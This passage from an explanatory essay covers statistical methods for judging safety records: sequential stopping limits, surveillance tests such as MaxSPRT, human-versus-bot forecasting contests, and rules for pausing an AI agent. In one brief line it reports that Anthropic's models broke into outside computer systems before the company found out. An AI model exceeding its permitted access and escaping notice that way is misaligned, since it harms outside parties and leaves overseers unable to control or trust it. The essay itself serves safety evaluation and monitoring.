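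People often argue that a system's risk must be low because it has not caused a catastrophe. The strongest support for this argument is that a long clean record rules out high rates of catastrophe. If a fleet had one catastrophe per 10 million miles on average, the chance of none in 271 million miles would be less than one in a hundred billion. Long use also covers many unusual conditions. Waymo argues that its cars regularly meet pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights, and that its crash rates would be higher if the cars couldn't cope. An evaluator who ignored this evidence would have no reason to trust the fleet more now than on its first day.

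A record with few incidents may show little about a particular risk, because most of the exposure may be irrelevant to it. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco, and many Waymos stopped and blocked major intersections. The relevant exposure for the risk from such stoppages is the number of power cuts, not miles driven. Even after five power cuts without a death, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a death in the next one would be 45% (1 − 0.05^(1/5)).

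For a low incident count to be evidence of safety, somebody also has to notice the harm when it happens. A fatal car crash is hard to miss, but Anthropic's models had broken into outside computer systems months before the company found out. The system must stay reasonably stable too, because a clean record for one version may be weak evidence of how safe the next one is.

These conditions can greatly reduce how much of a record counts. Suppose an AI agent has completed 10 million sessions with no known catastrophe. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.3 catastrophes per million sessions. But if only 1% of the sessions gave the agent enough access to cause a catastrophe, only 100,000 count. If people would have noticed only half of any catastrophes by now, the effective number falls to 50,000, and if a fifth of those sessions used the current version, it falls to 10,000. The upper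 limit is then 300 per million sessions with that access, a thousand times higher.

The formulas also assume that incidents are independent, but every car in a fleet may run the same software. Koopman worries that an update could make all of them dangerous on the same day. Even an ordinary crash can involve several cars from the same fleet. The Machine Record describes a crash in Phoenix in November 2026 in which a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into a second Waymo, and a person suffered life-threatening injuries. Waymo's method counts vehicles, so this one crash could raise its serious count from three to five.

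Testers can create rare conditions on purpose, which shows how a system handles them sooner than waiting for them to occur. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they checked, and it crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also revealed previously unknown dangerous situations. A system that passes such tests could still fail in conditions that the testers didn't think to include.

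## Looking at the results more than once

A test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the evaluator runs it once. But safety records and forecasting leaderboards grow every week, and people check them repeatedly. Each interim look, meaning an analysis made before all the planned data has arrived, creates another chance of a false alarm.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how fast false alarms build up. Two treatments are equally good, and at equally spaced looks the researchers test all the data so far at the 5% level:

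| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five tests on separate sets of data would have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of producing at least one false alarm. The chance is lower for five looks at the same growing data set because each look reuses the data from earlier ones. If the looks continue indefinitely, a false alarm is certain to occur eventually.

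Pocock also surveyed 40 cancer trials. Researchers in 33 of them had looked at interim results, but 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

### Stopping limits

The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at every look, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial stays at 5%. Statisticians measure the evidence by dividing the observed difference by its standard error. A single test needs a result of at least 1.96. For five looks, the three best-known sets of limits are:

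| Look | Pocock | Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 1.96 | 2.04 |

Pocock's limits make it easiest to stop early, but they make the final test demanding. The O'Brien–Fleming limits are 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k. Only an overwhelming result can therefore stop the trial at the first look, and the last test is almost the same as an ordinary single test.

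The choice of limits can change a trial's conclusion. Pocock's example is a lymphoma trial that compared two drug combinations. At the first look, tumours had shrunk in 21% of patients on one combination and 45% on the other. By the third look the rates were almost equal, at 45% and 47%. At the fifth they were 34% and 53%, a result of 2.06. This was below Pocock's limit of 2.41, and he called the difference "interesting but inconclusive". The same result would just have passed under the O'Brien–Fleming limits. Researchers therefore have to choose the limits before they see any data.

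These limits assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks, which is a problem if a regulator asks for an extra one. Lan and DeMets solved this with error spending, as *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* explains. The evaluator decides in advance how much of the 5% to use by the time any share of the data has arrived. A simple plan might use 1% by the time a fifth of the data is in and 2.5% by the halfway point. An extra look takes its share from the same 5%. The chance of error can still rise slightly above 5% if someone adds a look because the last result came close to the limit.

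The share of the data collected can differ from the share of the time that has passed. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* measures progress by the information fraction, which is the share of the planned outcome data collected so far. For incidents, the amount of exposure is a good measure. If use of an AI agent doubles every quarter, only 47% (7/15) of the year's exposure has occurred after three quarters, but an evaluator who went by the calendar would treat the record as 75% complete.

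### Why early stops exaggerate

Stopping limits control how often a trial stops by mistake, but the estimate when a trial stops early is still usually too large. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points, and halfway through a trial the estimate has a standard error of 5 points. The researchers stop then if the estimate is above 10.9, Pocock's limit for two looks. About 43% of such trials stop, and their average estimate is 14.6 points, because trials with lower estimates continue.

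*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) measured how much stopping early exaggerates a treatment's benefit in real trials. The researchers matched 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had not, across 63 medical questions. Reviewers who had not seen the results judged whether the trials were similar enough to compare. For each question, the researchers compared the relative risks in the two groups of trials. A relative risk of 0.8 means that the treatment cuts the risk of a bad outcome by 20%.

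On average, the relative risk in trials that stopped early was 0.71 times that in trials that did not (95% interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the risk reduction was 20% in the trials that did not stop early, it would typically be 43% in those that did. For 39 of the 63 questions, the combined results of the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit.

The exaggeration depended mostly on the number of outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. The ratio was 0.37 for trials that stopped with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 for those with more than 500. After Bassler and colleagues adjusted for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference to the exaggeration.

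Other researchers thought this too harsh. Korn and colleagues had found that when cancer trials stopped or reported early, their results seldom changed much with longer follow-up, and Freidlin and Korn found little exaggeration in a simulation when the true effect was large. Bassler and colleagues reply that nobody knows in advance whether the true effect is large, and that these studies leave out the cases where it is small or absent.

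Schou and Marschner (2011), in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring*, raise a more interesting objection, that the comparison group is also biased. Trials that could have stopped early but didn't tend to be the ones whose early results were low by chance. In the blood pressure example, their average estimate is 8.3 points, when the true effect is 10. If we combine all the trials, giving the completed ones double weight because they are twice as large, the average is exactly 10. Leaving out the stopped trials would therefore bias the combined estimate downward.

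The objection weakens the 0.71 figure but probably doesn't explain most of it, because only 13% of the comparison trials reported a stopping rule. Comparing the stopped trials with all the trials gave a ratio of 0.85, which understates the difference because the full set includes the stopped trials.

Bassler and colleagues add that stopping for harm causes the same bias. If an AI system's incident count sets off an alarm, the rate observed at that point is probably higher than the true rate, even if the alarm is right.

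### An incident count with a stopping limit

The agencies that watch for side effects of vaccines often use the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, explain how it works. At each look, the evaluator compares the observed number of events O with the number E expected if the product causes no extra harm. If O is larger than E, the strength of the evidence is

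O × ln(O/E) − (O − E)

and otherwise it is zero. Before monitoring starts, a computer simulates many records of a harmless product and notes the highest value in each. The alarm limit is the value that only 5% of those records exceed.

Suppose a buyer will tolerate two serious incidents per quarter from an AI agent, and plans four quarterly looks. The limit works out at about 1.84, which we can turn into a number of incidents:

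| End of quarter | Incidents expected so far | Incidents that raise the alarm | Chance of an alarm by now, tolerable rate | Chance of an alarm by now, double that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 1.7% | 21% |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 3.1% | 44% |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 4.0% | 59% |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 4.6% | 70% |

If the agent has had 3 incidents by the end of March, 8 by the end of June and 12 by the end of September, the alarm comes in September. Separate 5% tests at each look would have set the limits at 6, 9, 11 and 14, with a total false-alarm chance of 6.7%. In this example, looking repeatedly only slightly reduces the buyer's chance of detecting a doubled rate, from 73% with a single test at the end of the year to the 70% in the table. The single test also couldn't detect the doubled rate before December.

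Late corrections to the data can invalidate an alarm. Suppose the sixth incident in the first quarter turns out to be a duplicate. An agent with a tolerable rate has a 5.3% chance of five or more incidents in a quarter, so the first look alone would have used more than the whole year's allowance for false alarms. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, note that people who monitor vaccines often freeze the old data even when they know it is wrong, or restart the plan as if they had never looked. They propose deciding in advance how many events might later disappear and setting stricter limits to allow for them. If the buyer allows for one, limits of 7, 10, 13 and 16 are enough. Incidents missed earlier are less of a problem, because the evaluator can add them at the next look without raising the false-alarm rate.

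### Watching all the time

Some evaluators want to check every day and to stop whenever they like. They need a method that remains valid however often they look.

One such method is an e-process, a running score of the evidence against a claim. If the claim is true, the score's expected value is never more than 1, whenever the evaluator stops, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. For the AI agent, the score could start at 1, double with every incident, and be divided by 2.72 for each incident expected at the tolerable rate. A score of 20 would raise the alarm. That takes a running total of 8, 11, 13 and 16 incidents at the ends of the four quarters, compared with 6, 9, 12 and 15 for the planned looks. This method takes one or two more incidents to raise an alarm, but the buyer can check the score at any time and keep monitoring for years.

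Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, use the same idea to compare two forecasters. They calculate a confidence sequence, a range for the average difference in scores that they update after every outcome. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that all the updated ranges contain the true value, whereas an ordinary 95% interval is reliable only at one time chosen in advance. The method needs scores with a fixed maximum and minimum, such as the Brier score, but does not assume that the questions are alike or that the forecasters' skill stays constant.

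They tested it on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds. The betting odds were better on average, but the range didn't exclude a tie until about the 10,000th game. When two good forecasters are close, a few hundred questions may not be enough to show which is better.

Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, had already developed a test that allows stopping at any time, but it tests a different claim, that one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every occasion. Suppose Ann is better at forecasting elections and Bob is better at forecasting AI benchmarks. With enough data, the test can reject the claim that Ann is always at least as good as Bob, even if she is much better overall. Choe and Ramdas think the stricter claim makes sense when one forecasting model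 is an improved version of another. For two unrelated forecasters, people usually want to know which is better on average.

### Professionals against AI systems on Metaculus

Metaculus has run six seasonal contests between a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. For each yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities the bots and the humans gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means the bots gave that outcome about 82% as much probability as the humans did.

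| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The last score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which gives a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table follows from that p-value.

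The professionals won three of the first four seasons by a statistically significant margin. Each season has new questions, so each is a separate test. If the teams were always equally good, six tests at the 5% threshold would have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by six corrects for this. The results for the first two seasons of 2025 are still well within the stricter threshold, but the result for summer 2024 is no longer significant.

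Metaculus pointed out that a constant gap of about 15 points could explain all of the first four scores, even though they appear to show the bots falling further behind. If the gap was constant, chance would produce differences at least this large about 30% of the time. Metaculus had also added numerical and multiple-choice questions in 2025, which the bots found hard, and the professionals had become more used to working together.

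The evidence for an improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much stronger. The gap shrank by 18.8 points, and if nothing had changed, there would be only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a large difference. The bots improved on all three types of question, so a different mix of questions can't be the reason.

Neither season in 2026 shows that the teams are equal. Metaculus warned that the spring result "should not be confused with a tie". The summer score is closer to zero, but its interval is wider, so it is weaker evidence that the gap is small. Across both seasons, the professionals were ahead by about 1 point, with an interval from 4.1 points ahead to 2.1 behind. An evaluator could call the teams equivalent if they had decided in advance that a gap of five points didn't matter, but not if they had chosen two points. The change from spring to summer (p = 0.784) does not show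 whether the bots are still catching up.

Checking several measures has the same effect as checking on several dates. In spring the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 questions, which would be significant at the 1% level in a simple test. They didn't do significantly better on average because the bots' wins were often larger. Metaculus had used the average all along, so that measure should decide the result.

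Metaculus explains that it chose the ten bots by their scores on questions that the professionals did not answer. If it had picked the best ten of 173 bots on the questions that both groups answered, some would have been chosen through luck, and the bot team would have looked better than it was.

Each future season brings another chance of a false headline. Even if the teams are exactly equal from now on, there is a 22% chance that at least one of the next ten contests will show the bots significantly ahead. A confidence sequence would guard against this, but Metaculus would have to choose where it starts. The professionals have led by an average of 9.9 points over the six seasons so far, so a sequence that began in 2024 could still show the professionals ahead long after the bots had overtaken them.

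### What stopping limits can't correct

All these methods control errors that come from chance. They don't help if the results so far are a biased sample.

Schuemie and colleagues measured how much this matters. They listed 93 medical problems that the 2009 swine flu vaccine was not believed to cause, such as a bruised toe, and monitored them for nine months as if they were possible side effects. Any alarm was therefore false. One comparison was with patients from the previous year:

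| Correction | False alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% |
| Correction for bias only | 10.8% |
| Both | 5.4% |

MaxSPRT on its own still produced more than three times as many false alarms as it should have. The researchers estimated the bias by checking how far the vaccine appeared to raise the risk of health problems it doesn't cause. When they instead compared vaccinated people with themselves at other times, only 4.3% of those problems raised a false alarm even without any correction, so in that study a better comparison prevented more false alarms than a stricter limit did.

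An AI evaluator could use the same method. If companies that install an agent also start to report more broken laptops and power failures, which the agent can't have caused, they are probably reporting everything more carefully. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes a similar problem in American vaccine research. An older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its safer replacement, most likely because data collection had improved.

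Early-resolution bias can push a result past even the strictest limit. In the earlier example, the forecaster was right to make 100 forecasts of 20%, but the first eight questions to settle all ended as "yes". In an ordinary sample, the chance of that would be about 1 in 390,000, which is small enough to reach O'Brien and Fleming's first limit of 4.56.

A medical trial can go wrong in the same way when a treatment's harms come before its benefits. Suppose 1,000 patients have an operation and another 1,000 take a medicine. The operation kills 6% of patients at once, but afterwards only 3% of the survivors die each year. With the medicine, 8% die each year.

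| Time | Deaths after the operation | Deaths with the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 74 | 41 |
| 5 years | 193 | 341 |

After six months, about a fifth of the eventual deaths have occurred, so a plan with five looks would have its first look around then. The test statistic is about 3.1 in favour of the medicine, past Pocock's limit of 2.41. The trial stops before the survival curves would have crossed, at about 14 months, and doctors recommend the medicine even though it leads to far more deaths within five years.

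The limit worked correctly, because the operation really was worse over six months. The result wasn't a fluke either, since these are the numbers we should expect. The O'Brien–Fleming limit of 4.56 would have let this trial continue, but a trial with 3,000 patients in each group would give a result of 5.4 and stop too. An AI agent that makes fewer immediate mistakes than human programmers, but leaves more security flaws for attackers to find a year later, would pass an early test for the same reason.

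The measured effect of a treatment can also change between looks. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a trial of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer, under several stopping plans. Under an O'Brien–Fleming plan, the new treatment appeared to cut the rate of progression or death by 27% after a third of the planned events, but by only 13% after two thirds. The trial would have continued under that plan, but a Pocock plan would have stopped it at the second look because the treatment no longer seemed promising enough.

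The best protection is a minimum follow-up time. If the important harm takes a year to appear, the evaluator shouldn't stop the study at three months for a good result, however strong. The minimum shouldn't prevent stopping early for harm, because waiting could hurt more people.

### Pausing a system and declaring it safe

A buyer who suspects that an AI agent is dangerous can pause it, keep it running under close watch, or declare it safe and stop watching so closely. These choices need different amounts of evidence because some are worse to get wrong than others.

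Suppose pausing an agent for a month loses the buyer 1 unit, while running a dangerous agent for a month under close watch does 10 units of harm. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the agent is dangerous is above 10%. Suppose also that ending the close watch saves 1 unit, but a dangerous agent would then do 100 units of harm before anyone noticed. The buyer should declare the agent safe only if the chance is below 1%. Between 1% and 10%, the buyer should keep the agent running under close watch.

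We can turn these thresholds into incident counts. Suppose the buyer starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the agent averages four serious incidents per quarter instead of the tolerable two. Four incidents in the first quarter raise that probability to just over 10%, so the buyer should pause. If incidents instead arrive at exactly the tolerable rate, the probability falls below 1% after about eight months.

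The MaxSPRT limit for the first quarter was six incidents. With a limit of four, the chance of catching a dangerous agent in that quarter rises from 21% to 57%, but the chance of pausing an acceptable one rises from 1.7% to 14%. That trade-off is reasonable if the pause is short and inexpensive. The rule is based directly on the consequences of each kind of mistake rather than on a 5% false-alarm rate, but it depends heavily on the initial assumption that the agent has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Another buyer might put that chance at 1% or 20%.

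A low threshold for pausing has drawbacks. Staff who have sat through several needless pauses may start to ignore the alarm, and a company that knows a fourth report will shut down its product has a reason not to file it. A pause also stops the collection of data that could settle the question. Sometimes pausing is dangerous. If driverless taxis have fewer serious crashes than human drivers, taking them off the road for a month sends their passengers back to riskier drivers, so the threshold should be higher.

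The buyer should therefore decide beforehand what would end a pause, such as a repaired fault and a clean run in a test environment. Without such a rule, a temporary pause that causes little disruption can become permanent and cause much more, or the vendor can switch the agent back on as soon as people stop paying attention. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, recommends that researchers who stop a trial early state the reason and who made the decision. A vendor that pauses an AI system could publish the same information and the dates of all earlier looks at the results that didn't lead to a pause.
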